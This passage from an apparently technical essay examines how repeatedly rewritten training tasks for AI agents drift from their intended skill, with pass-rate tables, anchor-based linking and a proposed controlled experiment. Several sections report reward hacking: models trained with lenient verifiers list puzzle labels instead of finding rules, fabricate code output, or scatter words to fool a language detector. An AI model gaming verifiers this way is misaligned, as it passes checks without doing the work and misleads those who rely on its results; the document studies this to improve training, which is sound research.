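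Real losses may not follow the formula exactly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit documents and then reverse each edit, so that a perfect model would restore the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 96.8% of the content after one round trip and 80.9% after ten. A constant loss of 3.2% per trip would have left 72%, so the damage accumulated more slowly than the formula predicts. Early results were also a poor guide to later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% after one trip, but after ten GPT 5 preserved 48% and Kimi K2.5 preserved 64%. Python files were the exception, since 17 of the 19 models handled them without loss. A rewriter may therefore keep a task's code intact more reliably than its instruction.

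The formula also treats each rewrite as independent. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes earlier research in which models that repeatedly rewrote code made large changes at first and then settled into similar versions. In chains of rewritten text, properties such as difficulty converged towards fixed values. Drift in a loop might slow down in the same way, but many lineages might also drift in the same direction, towards the kind of task the rewriter tends to write.

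Comparing a task with its seed can also miss changes in meaning, because after many rounds almost everything in the task is different. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested whether model judges detect an altered meaning, such as "often" becoming "always". The judges wrongly approved the same alteration 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite. Giving them a checklist cut false approvals of those rewrites by 24 to 76 points. A judge that compares a round-15 task with its seed should therefore check each item in the written specification rather than just decide whether the two tasks are alike.

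### Fifteen rounds of terminal tasks

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, ran 15 rounds of rewriting with a system called Recursive Synthetic Terminal Tasks (RST). They started from 639 command-line tasks in TerminalWorld, a dataset built from records of real terminal sessions.

In each round, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrites the parent tasks. For each parent, the system selects one of 40 kinds of change, such as converting a file format or diagnosing an error from logs. The model plans which parts of the parent's behaviour must stay, what new requirement to add and what the verifier will check. It then extends the reference solution before adapting the verifier and the instruction to match. In a three-round trial, 74% of candidates passed validation with this order, compared with 55% when the model wrote the instruction first. As in *FACET*, part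 of that gain may come from verifiers that require incidental details of the reference solution.

The system has two conditions for accepting a task. Oracle validity requires the reference solution to pass the verifier in a fresh sandbox, which a program can test by running the solution. Contract validity requires the instruction to state everything the verifier checks, unless an agent can infer it from the files in the workspace. Testing this depends largely on a language model that compares the parts of the task and repairs mismatches.

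Accepted tasks enter the training pool, and about 1,000 of them become parents in the next round. Limits on how many parents can share an ancestor, a category or a type of rewrite keep a few patterns from dominating. The 15 rounds produced 37,484 tasks at about five cents each.

| | Round 1 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of the reference solution | 67 lines | 374 lines |
| Median number of commands in the solution | 40 | 244 |
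| Median number of checks in the verifier | 17 | 57 |
| Median length of the instruction | 85 words | 122 words |
| Tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved within four attempts | 90% | 2.5% |
| Average share of checks that it passed | 97% | 17% |
| Median requirement coverage | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Lexical distance from Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.358 | 0.433 |
| Seeds with descendants, out of the 363 represented in round 1 | 100% | 60% |

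In the seed task of one lineage, the agent has to run a comparison tool on two pairs of files and save the results in three formats, which takes ten lines of commands. In round 1, the list of comparisons moves into a configuration file. By round 5, that file may contain errors, which the agent has to diagnose and fix first. By round 15, the agent must also repair the data files, reconcile expected and observed counts, write two reports and pass the project's tests, and the reference solution has 347 lines.

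Li and colleagues say that the core objective stayed the same throughout. That is true of the output, since the agent still produces comparison reports, but almost all of the work in round 15 is diagnosis and repair, which the seed task did not require. The later tasks have drifted if the intended skill is operating a command-line tool, but they are better examples than the seed if it is sustained work in a terminal, which is what RST is meant to train.

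### Whether the later tasks are harder for the right reason

Li and colleagues infer from the longer solutions and the falling success rate that the rewrites produced "genuinely greater task difficulty". They are right that the tasks must have caused the fall, because the solver and its settings stayed the same in every round. Successful attempts by GPT-5.6-sol on late tasks also take more than 100 steps, which is direct evidence that these tasks involve more work.

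The growth in the reference solutions is weaker evidence. The prompts ask for a longer solution, and a filter rejects any rewrite that changes fewer than eight lines of the solution or twelve lines of the verifier. The growth therefore shows that the rewriter followed the prompts, but not that the shortest correct solution grew as much.

Longer tasks can also have much lower pass rates without any step becoming harder. If a solver passes 90% of tasks within four attempts, it passes 44% of single attempts, assuming the attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard. If each task has 17 independent checks of equal difficulty, the solver passes each check about 95% of the time. With 57 such checks, it would pass all of them in 6% of single attempts and succeed within four attempts on 23% of tasks. The extra checks alone could therefore account for a fall from 90% to 23%.

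They cannot account for the fall in partial credit. If each check were as easy as before, the solver would still pass about 95% of them, but by round 15 it passed only 17%. Several things could explain this:

- individual steps became harder;
- later steps depend on earlier ones, so one early mistake fails many checks;
- the solver ran out of time or turns;
- the verifier checks things that the solver had no way of knowing.

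The first two may be legitimate sources of difficulty if the intended skill is something like sustained terminal work. The last is irrelevant to the intended skill, and a limit on turns may be too. Under the strictest of three scoring thresholds, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-sol both passed about 72% of seeds, but only 4% and 7% of round-15 tasks, respectively. Because the two solvers performed similarly on both the seeds and the rewrites, comparing them can't show whether more skill would help.

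A later audit gives reason to take unstated requirements seriously. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on training a terminal agent from a team that overlaps with RST's, describes how a language model audited RST tasks. Judging by the tasks' content, the model accepted 5,902, marked 3,251 as borderline and rejected 5,847, or 39% of the total. It rejected tasks outright for hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts in the solution and verifiers too weak to confirm the goal. Yang and colleagues then had the instructions of 6,875 tasks repaired. The audit shows that passing RST's own checks was weak evidence of contract validity, but its results aren't broken down by reason for rejection or by round, so it's unclear how much of the fall in pass rates came from hidden requirements.

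#### What the alignment figures support

Requirement coverage is the share of the instruction's requirements that the verifier's checks reflect. Its rise from 0.42 to 0.57 suggests that verifiers in later rounds accept incomplete work less often, although the median task in round 15 still has no check for 43% of its stated requirements. The rise is not evidence of contract validity, which concerns whether each check is based on the instruction or workspace.

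The instructions also grew much more slowly than the verifiers. The medians work out to about five words of instruction per check in round 1 and two in round 15. Li and colleagues intend this, because an instruction that lists every check encourages agents to satisfy the list without doing the work. Their prompts move details into documents in the workspace, so finding out what the task requires becomes a larger part of the job. That is appropriate if the intended skill is, for example, working in an unfamiliar project, but it adds irrelevant difficulty if the skill is carrying out a clear request.

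In a separate quality review, average scores for the tasks' training value rose from 4.33 in round 1 to 4.85 in round 15, out of 5. The rise may reflect how tasks were selected, because the averages cover only the best 40 reviewed tasks from round 1 and the best 10 from round 15. Taking a smaller group from the top usually raises an average even if the tasks are no better. The reviewers were also copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that wrote the tasks.

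#### What the diversity figures support

The mix of subject areas barely changed over the 15 rounds, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a collapse in diversity. However, their analysis gives each task the subject area of its seed, so a descendant of a version-control task counts as version control even if most of the work is now repairing configuration files. The stable mix shows that seeds from most areas still have descendants, but not that those descendants still require the skills of those areas.

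The types of rewrite also stayed balanced, which was the purpose of the limits on each type. Tasks within a round became more alike. The median similarity between a task and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.22 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. A median of 0.46 is still well short of duplication, but the rise is what one would expect if every lineage received the same kinds of additions.

Seed coverage also fell. Of the 639 original seeds, 363 had descendants in round 1 and 218 had descendants in round 15, which is 60% of the round 1 count and 34% of the original seeds. If tasks that are hard to extend drop out first, the skills they required disappear too, causing construct underrepresentation.

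Lexical distance, which measures how much word frequencies in the instructions differ from those in an outside benchmark, rose for all three benchmarks Li and colleagues examined. Together with the absence of long shared phrases, this supports their claim that the rewrites did not copy the benchmarks, which matters for interpreting the gains from training on these tasks. But construct drift would also make the tasks less like independent examples of terminal work, so the rise is not evidence that the skill stayed the same.

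### When the policy changes too

RST measured every round with a fixed solver. A loop that targets a pass rate uses the policy it is training, which changes over time. If the loop targets 50% throughout and the policy improves, a task with a 50% pass rate in week ten is harder than one with a 50% pass rate in week one. The reported pass rate stays flat, so it doesn't show the improvement or any change in what the tasks require.

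Educational testing has the same problem when different groups take different versions of a test. As *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (2026) explains, questions look easier when an abler group answers them. Test developers therefore include anchor items, identical questions that appear in every version. Linking uses the anchors to put difficulties from both versions on one scale:

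$$b_{\text{new scale}} = A\,b_{\text{old scale}} + B.$$

In the Rasch model $A$ is 1, so only the shift $B$ has to be estimated.

Anchor tasks in a training loop are tasks that nobody rewrites or trains on. Suppose a designer runs the policy many times on five anchor tasks in week one and again in week ten. The policy's change on the ability scale is the week-ten value of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ minus the week-one value, where $p$ is the pass rate.

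| Anchor | Pass rate in week 1 | Pass rate in week 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 55% | 1.2 |
| B | 38% | 67% | 1.2 |
| C | 50% | 77% | 1.2 |
| D | 62% | 84% | 1.2 |
| E | 50% | 98% | 3.9 |

The policy has gained 1.2 units of ability, as measured by each of four anchors. A rewrite it passes half the time in week ten is therefore 1.2 units harder than one it passed half the time in week one. The week-one policy would have passed the harder rewrite only 23% of the time.

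Anchor E shows item parameter drift, a change in an item's statistical properties between occasions. Its text is unchanged, but it has become much easier relative to the other tasks, perhaps because a copy leaked into the training data. In construct drift, by contrast, the task itself changes. Averaging all five anchors would put the gain at 1.7 units. Using E as the only anchor would put it at 3.9 units and make the other four tasks appear 2.7 units harder. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) shows that the responses fit equally well whether E became easier or the other four became harder. Choosing between these accounts requires an assumption, such as that most anchors are stable.

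That assumption often holds in established tests. *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift Study* (He, 2022) re-estimated the difficulty of thousands of items from an American school test at least four years after their first calibration. A statistical check flagged 4.2% to 6.9% of them, depending on the subject, when chance alone would flag about 5%. A common rule of thumb treats a change of more than 0.3 units as a warning. The study had about 200,000 responses per item on average, but a loop with eight rollouts per task can't use so fine a threshold. For anchor C, the standard error of the change would be 1.1 units. Pooling 25 such anchors would reduce the standard error of the policy's overall gain to about 0.2, which is precise enough to track the policy but doesn't make it possible to judge a single anchor.

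#### Linking back to the start

The designer could link each week to the one before, but each link adds some error. If the errors are independent with a standard error of 0.2, the total after 15 links has a standard error of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for a direct link to the first week. In *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2011) used data from 44 administrations of the SAT, an American admissions test. They found that conversions relying on a single link each time moved further from the official ones as the chain grew. The accumulated error is sometimes too small to matter. Puhan (2007), in *Scale Drift in Equating on a Test That Employs Cut Scores*, found that it had little effect on who passed three tests.

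In *A Scale Drift Study*, Liu, Curley and Low (2009) compared SAT scales directly by giving a 1994 version and a 2001 version of the test again in 2005. They found that the verbal scale had drifted upwards and the mathematics scale downwards. Comparing a rewritten task directly with its seed likewise avoids the weakness of a long chain of comparisons.

Anchors must also be given in the same context every time. In 1986, an American national survey of reading recorded large falls in the scores of 9- and 17-year-olds. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) describes a follow-up analysis that attributed the falls mainly to asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Its advice was, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." For an agent, this means keeping each anchor's container, tools, time limits and verifier fixed along with its text.

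#### Running the old policy on new tasks

A saved early policy can serve as the weaker solver that exposes tasks with two readings, and linking predicts how often it should pass a sound rewrite. In the example, the week-one policy should pass 23% of the time if the rewrite depends on the same ability as the anchors. It passes tasks with two readings about half the time. Flagging rewrites that it passes in at least 13 of 32 attempts would catch 89% of the tasks with two readings and flag only 2% of the rewrites that fit the prediction. Someone has to read each flagged rewrite, because it may still be sound but depend on a part of the skill that training has not improved.

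### A monitoring routine

The following routine combines these measurements. The numbers are starting points for a loop with eight rollouts per task.

| When | What the designer does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | Sets aside at least 25 reviewed anchors of varied difficulty, freezes their environments and saves the starting policy | Nothing yet, but later comparisons depend on it |
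| Every round | Runs the current policy on the anchors and links directly to the first round | How much the policy has improved, and how hard the new tasks are on the original scale |
| Every round | Counts proposed, accepted and rejected rewrites by type, and the seeds that still have descendants | A type of change that is taking over, or a part of the skill that is disappearing |
| Every round | Runs the starting policy on a sample of new rewrites | Tasks that do not depend on the ability the anchors measure |
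| Every five rounds | Compares the newest task in every lineage with its seed, using the specification as a checklist | Drift that comparison with the parent missed |

The designer should read an anchor before dropping it, and drop only clear outliers. Steedle (2022), in *Finding Stability*, compared five ways of flagging unstable anchors in the ACT, another American admissions test. The method that flagged the most anchors, typically 30–40%, also gave the largest errors in the linked scores. If most anchors that require the same operation shift together, the policy has probably learned that operation, and dropping them would hide real progress.

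Counting accepted rewrites by type matters because differences in acceptance rates also accumulate over rounds. Suppose the rewriter proposes two kinds of change equally often, and the loop accepts 60% of those that add a report to write but only 30% of those that add a condition to the analysis. After 15 accepted rewrites, a task will on average have gained ten reports and five conditions. No single round looks unusual, but a task meant to train data analysis has become mostly a task about writing reports.

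The designer should retire a lineage when its newest task fails the comparison with the seed, then find the most recent ancestor that passes, remove everything after it from the training set, and restart from that ancestor or from the seed. Suppose 98% of rewrites keep the construct, and a comparison every five rounds catches four out of five drifted lineages and never rejects a sound one. After round 15, 97% of the remaining lineages keep the construct, compared with 74% without the comparison. The comparison doesn't have to be very accurate, because a drifted lineage it misses is checked again five rounds later.

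The results also show whether five rounds is the right interval between comparisons. If 45 of 50 lineages pass at round five, about 98% of rewrites preserved the intended skill in each round. If only 39 pass, the figure is about 95%, and a comparison every two rounds would probably be better, based on the table of compounding losses.

Restarting a lineage loses some of the difficulty it has built up. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes limiting drift in advance by giving the task generator human-written examples as it writes new tasks. A rewriting loop could do the same by giving the rewriter the original seed and its specification in every round, along with the parent.

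## Testing whether training on rewritten tasks teaches the intended skill

To find out what a policy learns from a task, we have to train it on that task, because inspection can show only what the task requires. RLAnything and RST both report that their trained policies scored higher on benchmark tasks that had not been rewritten.

### Gains from training on rewrites

Wang and colleagues trained policies with and without the rewriter. They kept the rest of the system in place, including the reward model that learns alongside the policy. The table gives accuracy in percent.

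| Test tasks | Before training | Fixed tasks | Rewritten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, same categories as in training | 40.4 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| Desktop, new categories | 16.1 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| ALFWorld, in domain | 39.0 | 55.6 | 60.2 |
| ALFWorld, out of domain | 44.9 | 61.8 | 63.6 |
| LiveBench, coding | 31.3 | 40.0 | 43.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.9 | 31.7 | 34.1 |
| CodeContests | 21.2 | 26.5 | 27.3 |

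Rewriting raised all seven scores. Wang and colleagues included the ready-made variants of 47 desktop tasks in every training set, so extra human-prepared tasks do not explain the desktop gain.

Some of the gains are small, such as the 1.8 points on the out-of-domain ALFWorld tasks, which amount to two or three tasks out of 134. Each score averages three evaluation runs, and random variation in those runs alone could give the difference a standard error of up to 3.4 points. The agreement across three quite different settings is more convincing than any single row. The 230 desktop test tasks in the first row appear to be the same 230 that the policy trained on, in their original wording, so that row does not test the policy on new tasks. But the policy did not train on the new categories, which cover the Chrome browser and jobs that span several programs.

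This comparison measures the total effect of turning on the rewriter, which changes more than the content of the tasks. The reward model's agreement with a stronger model also rose, from 88.7% to 91.3% on desktop steps and from 52.4% to 56.4% in ALFWorld, so part of the policy's gain may come from better feedback. Rewriting also gives the policy more varied tasks and moves their pass rates into a range where GRPO-style training gets more signal. All of these could raise the score even if some rewrites no longer tested the intended skill.

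A rough model shows how much drift a gain can hide. Let $d$ be the share of accepted rewrites that lost the construct, $g$ the gain from training only on sound rewrites, and $h$ the loss from training only on drifted ones. The overall gain is then about

$$(1-d)\,g - d\,h.$$

The 2.5 points in the first row could come from a set with no drift and $g=2.5$, or equally well from one in which a quarter of the rewrites drifted, with $g=4$ and $h=2$.

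The tests also can't separate skills that they all require. In ALFWorld, rewrites that call for a rarer object give the policy practice in searching. The test tasks require searching too, so scores can rise even if planning doesn't improve.

For RST, Li and colleagues had Qwen3.5 models attempt the rewritten terminal tasks and then fine-tuned the models to imitate the successful attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Qwen3.5-27B scored 41.2% before training, 42.3% after training on one round of rewrites, 44.6% after two and 47.9% after three. The three-round gain of 6.7 points is about four times its standard error, but the one-round gain of 1.1 points could easily be due to chance. A larger model rose from 43.8% to 49.4%, and both models also improved on two other terminal benchmarks.

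Each added round also brought more transcripts, so these figures don't show whether later rewrites teach more than earlier ones. To control for quantity, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same model separately on six datasets, with the same number of tokens to imitate in each (about 36 million). The model scored 46.8% after training on the RST transcripts and 42.7% after training on the best of the five public datasets. So something other than quantity matters, but it may not be the rewriting. Qwen3.5 itself produced the RST transcripts, whereas the public datasets came with their own. Li and colleagues also didn't train the model on the 639 seed tasks alone for comparison.

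Reinforcement learning on all 37,484 tasks raised the same model to 49.4% on Terminal-Bench 2 and from 22.7% to 32.0% on Terminal-Bench Hard. Many tasks in that pool were flawed, since the audit in *T1* rejected 39% of the RST tasks it covered. A training set can evidently raise scores on independent tests even when it contains many flawed tasks.

### What wrong rewards cost

Wrong answer keys are a convenient way to measure the harm from bad tasks because researchers can control how many there are. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, using the model's own earlier mistakes as the wrong answers. They varied the share of wrong answers and compared the results with training on only correct ones. Every share they tested reduced accuracy, and the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

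The model's average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong answers than with the correct ones. The model could easily reproduce the wrong answers because they were its own common mistakes. Someone watching only the reward curve would have preferred the run that taught the model less. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random whole numbers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model.

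Zhu and Kang's other experiment used errors that people had made. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of English questions, each paired with the database query that answers it. One person proposed corrections and another verified them, and 372 of the examples were changed. Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. On a corrected test set, the models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the originals.

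This is close to what happens in a rewriting loop. Many of the errors came from ambiguous questions, and both versions of the training set contain the same 600 examples. But correcting an answer key also changes how often a policy matches it, so the two sets probably differed in pass rate as well as correctness.

Earlier work had reached the opposite conclusion. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. When they trained it on wrong answer keys, it came within 5% of the model trained on correct keys. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (2025), Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and their model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards.

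Zhu and Kang found that some of the supposedly wrong answers were right, which is part of the explanation. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program marked the listed answer wrong because it was written in a different form.

The benchmark explains more of the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If a model has already seen the test problems, almost any further training may be enough to make it recall the answers. Those gains largely vanished on newer problems, and Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

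The result from Lv and colleagues needs a different explanation because the errors in their experiment were random reversals, while the wrong answer keys in Zhu and Kang's experiment matched mistakes the model tended to make. This difference explains much of the disagreement in this literature.

### Random and systematic errors

A random error is equally likely on every correct rollout, and equally likely on every incorrect one. A systematic error depends on some other feature of the task or rollout, such as the answer's format. A policy can learn to avoid or exploit systematic errors, but not random ones.

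The effect of random errors follows from GRPO's formula. As before, let $a$ and $f$ be the chances that the verifier accepts correct and incorrect work, and let $p$ be the pass rate. On average, a correct rollout has an advantage of $(a-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and an incorrect one has $(f-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The gap between them is

$$\frac{a-f}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

In *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), this gap between $a$ and $f$ determines the direction of learning. If $a$ is larger, correct work becomes more common, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If the two are equal, there is no systematic change, and if $f$ is larger, the policy gets worse. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs with artificial errors in the rewards, and the model went from improving to getting worse where the formula predicts. Their theory also implies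 that random errors don't change the final accuracy, but in practice training stops at some point, so slower learning produces a weaker model.

The formula applies to tasks with an ambiguous date format. Suppose a rewriter produces many such tasks, and the verifier accepts only day-first dates in half of them and only month-first dates in the other half. If the tasks don't indicate which format is required, the policy can't predict the rejections, so they are effectively random, with $a=0.5$ and $f=0$.

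| Rollouts with correct analysis | Gap, sound task | Gap, ambiguous task | Ambiguous as a share of sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 58% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 1.0 | 30% |
| 99% | 10.1 | 1.0 | 10% |

Ambiguous tasks therefore still teach data analysis to a policy that is bad at it, but they teach less as the policy improves during training.

If every verifier accepts only dates that start with the day, the error is systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this case. Two small models practised decimal arithmetic while the verifier made one chosen kind of error. With a perfect verifier, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

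| Error in the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Random rejections or random acceptances | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower learning, but continued improvement |
| Accepts answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy stops rising early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops rising early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

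Under the verifier that rejected English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. The other scattered repetitive words through its answers until the language detector stopped classifying them as English. Both had to learn an arbitrary habit before they could earn rewards for arithmetic, and then their arithmetic improved. A rewriter that always uses day-first dates may likewise only slow the policy's learning of data analysis. But the habit remains after training, and it would produce wrong dates for a user who expects the month first.

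The last two rows of the table show the same kind of error with very different results. The models that learned to write "Certainly" mostly went on to do the arithmetic properly, while those that learned to write "python" produced code and then made up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage, the average advantage, under a perfect verifier, of the rollouts that contain the rewarded feature. Rewarding the feature slows progress if those rollouts are better than average at the real task, and destroys the skill if they are common and worse than average.

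A designer can estimate the conditional advantage before training by grading some of the starting policy's rollouts by hand. The verifier's overall error rate is a poor substitute for this estimate. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-misses their verifier accepted, so that only errors on one side of the right answer passed. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the trained models were worse.

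### When a lenient verifier does harm

In one family of logic puzzles, a model is given trains labelled eastbound or westbound and has to state the rule behind the labels, for instance that trains with a red car go east. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with RLVR often listed each train's label instead of finding the rule. The verifier accepted these lists because it checked only whether the labels were correct. Models without RLVR training did not produce such lists. Other differences between the models could explain this, but Gupta and Joshi describe a training run from the same work in which the verifier's score and the true score began to diverge after about 250 steps. The two scores did not diverge when a stricter verifier rejected the lists.

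Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found almost no harm from a lenient verifier. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python exercises, with rewards either from the exercises' original tests, about three per exercise, or from a different set of about 105 tests per exercise. Both versions used the same tasks, random seeds and amount of computing, and Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and roughly half of the programs that passed them but would have failed the larger set had real bugs. On separate exercises, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points, with an upper limit of 0.75. Two other model families gave similar results.

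The difference probably depends on whether one trick works on every task. Listing the labels solves every puzzle of that type and is easier than finding the rule. The buggy programs that passed Zhang's weak tests had little in common, and in the largest group of them, all 55 were different. The untrained models already wrote programs with the same faults, and the faults did not become more frequent over 400 training steps. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) draws a compatible conclusion, that RLVR makes accepted answers more common without changing the kinds of answer among them. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the exercises were short, so a stronger model with more room to explore might find a trick that these models missed.

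Faults are more dangerous when they repeat across tasks, and a rewriter is likely to produce repeated faults because the same program rewrites every task. For example, if it tends to write tests that check a table's layout but not its totals, a policy that learns to get the layout right will pass all of those tasks even if the totals are wrong.

The pass-rate filter then determines which faults reach the policy. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish wrong answer keys that the policy sometimes produces, which training reinforces, from unreachable keys, which the policy never produces and which waste rollouts. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 problems, and its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% when a tenth of the problems had unreachable keys and 36.1% when half did. A minimum pass rate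 removes the unreachable keys but keeps many of the wrong keys that the policy sometimes produces.

These studies leave a large gap for anyone who trains agents. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy, none trains an agent over many steps against a faulty verifier, 44 use a Qwen model, and most use mathematics. Almost all of them vary whether the reward is correct, but in a drifted task the reward can be correct for a different skill.

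### The missing experiment

To find out whether drift matters, a researcher has to vary it while holding difficulty constant. The experiment needs copies of one starting policy, trained on three sets of tasks:

| Group | Training tasks |
|---|---|
| Originals | Seed tasks as people wrote them |
| Pass rate only | Rewrites that meet the loop's acceptance rule |
| Checked | Rewrites that meet the rule and also match the written specification of the skill |

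The two sets of rewrites should share as many tasks as possible. Suppose the loop accepts 1,000 rewrites, and checkers who don't know the pass rates find that 200 of them no longer require the intended skill. The unchecked set contains all 1,000, and the checked set replaces each of those 200 with a different rewrite of the same seed that passes the check and has a similar pass rate. The sets then share 800 tasks, so any difference between the two trained policies comes from the other 200. The test of R-Zero's invalid questions used this structure, but it didn't cover valid questions that test a different skill.

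Matching pass rates requires fresh rollouts, because the scores that got a rewrite accepted are biased towards the target range. Even with 32 new rollouts per task, the standard error for a task near 50% is about 9 points, so the researcher should match the groups on their distribution of pass rates and not rely on matched pairs of individual tasks.

The originals are harder to match on difficulty because the loop rewrites the seeds that are too easy or too hard, so the researcher has to find other seeds that already have middling pass rates. Comparing these seeds with the rewrites shows whether rewrites teach as well as human-written tasks of equal difficulty. A fourth group that trains on the seeds the loop would have rewritten is also worth adding, because comparing it with the rewrites shows what rewriting achieves in practice.

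All the task sets should stay fixed during training. If the loop kept rewriting tasks, each policy would soon receive different ones, and the groups would no longer be comparable. Every group gets the same number of rollouts. If one group's rollouts are much longer, the researcher can also compare the policies after equal numbers of generated tokens.

#### What to test afterwards

A single test of the intended skill would not show what a policy learned in its place. The checkers' reasons for rejecting the 200 rewrites suggest what to look for, and the researcher should write the tests before training starts. For the data-analysis tasks about a shop's sales, they might be:

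| Learned behaviour | Test | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | New tasks that people write from the specification, with every format stated | Pass rate |
| Writing the day first | Tasks that leave the date format open and accept either order | Share of answers with the day first |
| Looking for the largest single sale | Pairs of tasks in which that sale falls on the best day or on another day | Difference in pass rate within pairs |
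| Tax knowledge | Questions about tax rules with no data to analyse | Pass rate |

The people who write the new data-analysis tasks should not have seen the rewriter's output, so that the tests don't share its habits.

The results could come out in several ways:

| Intended skill | Substitute behaviours | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Checked above pass rate only, and both above originals | Stronger in the pass-rate group | Rewriting works, but drift costs part of the benefit |
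| Checked above originals, pass rate only no better than originals | Stronger in the pass-rate group | Rewriting helps only with a check of the construct |
| Both sets of rewrites equal, and above originals | No difference | Drift at this rate is harmless, and a pass-rate rule is enough |
| Both sets of rewrites equal, and above originals | Stronger in the pass-rate group | The policy learns unwanted habits that do not yet hurt the skill |
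| Pass rate only above checked | No difference | The check removes useful tasks, or the specification is too narrow |
| Neither set of rewrites above matched originals | Any | Gains from rewriting come from better pass rates, not from better tasks |

The third row is the strongest case for current practice, and Zhang's result makes it plausible. Supporting it requires evidence that the two policies are equally good, not just a failure to find a difference. Zhang set a margin of 1.5 points beforehand and showed that the gap was smaller, and this experiment also needs a margin set in advance.

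#### How large it has to be

Suppose the skill test has 400 tasks with four attempts at each, and accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With five runs per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 1.2 points. This design would detect a gap of 3.4 points, which was the final gap in the test of R-Zero's questions, where 40% of the training set differed. If only 20% of the tasks differ and the harm is proportional to that share, the expected gap is 1.7 points, and detecting it with the same confidence would take about 20 runs per group.

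To begin with fewer resources, researchers can raise the share of drifted tasks in the pass-rate group to half or more and see whether drift can do harm at all. If no harm appears, the experiment with the natural share is hardly worth running. If some does, they can test intermediate shares to see how quickly the harm grows, as Zhu and Kang did with wrong answers.

Training must also run long enough, because a comparison after a short run could miss the effect. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on problems with correct and incorrect keys rose together at first and separated only later, and the two sets of R-Zero questions showed the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi recommend using more than one model family, test problems newer than the models, and a baseline that rewards only the format of an answer. They also suggest measuring success over several attempts as well as one, because Zhu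 and Kang's model looked better than its untrained version only on the first attempt.

A designer who can't do any new training can still run part of the experiment by testing the loop's starting policy and its trained policy for substitute behaviours. If the share of answers with the day first has risen from 50% to 95%, the policy has learned a convention that nobody meant to teach. The comparison doesn't identify which rewrites were responsible, but it takes only a few hundred rollouts, and the designer can use the results to decide which rewrites to read first.
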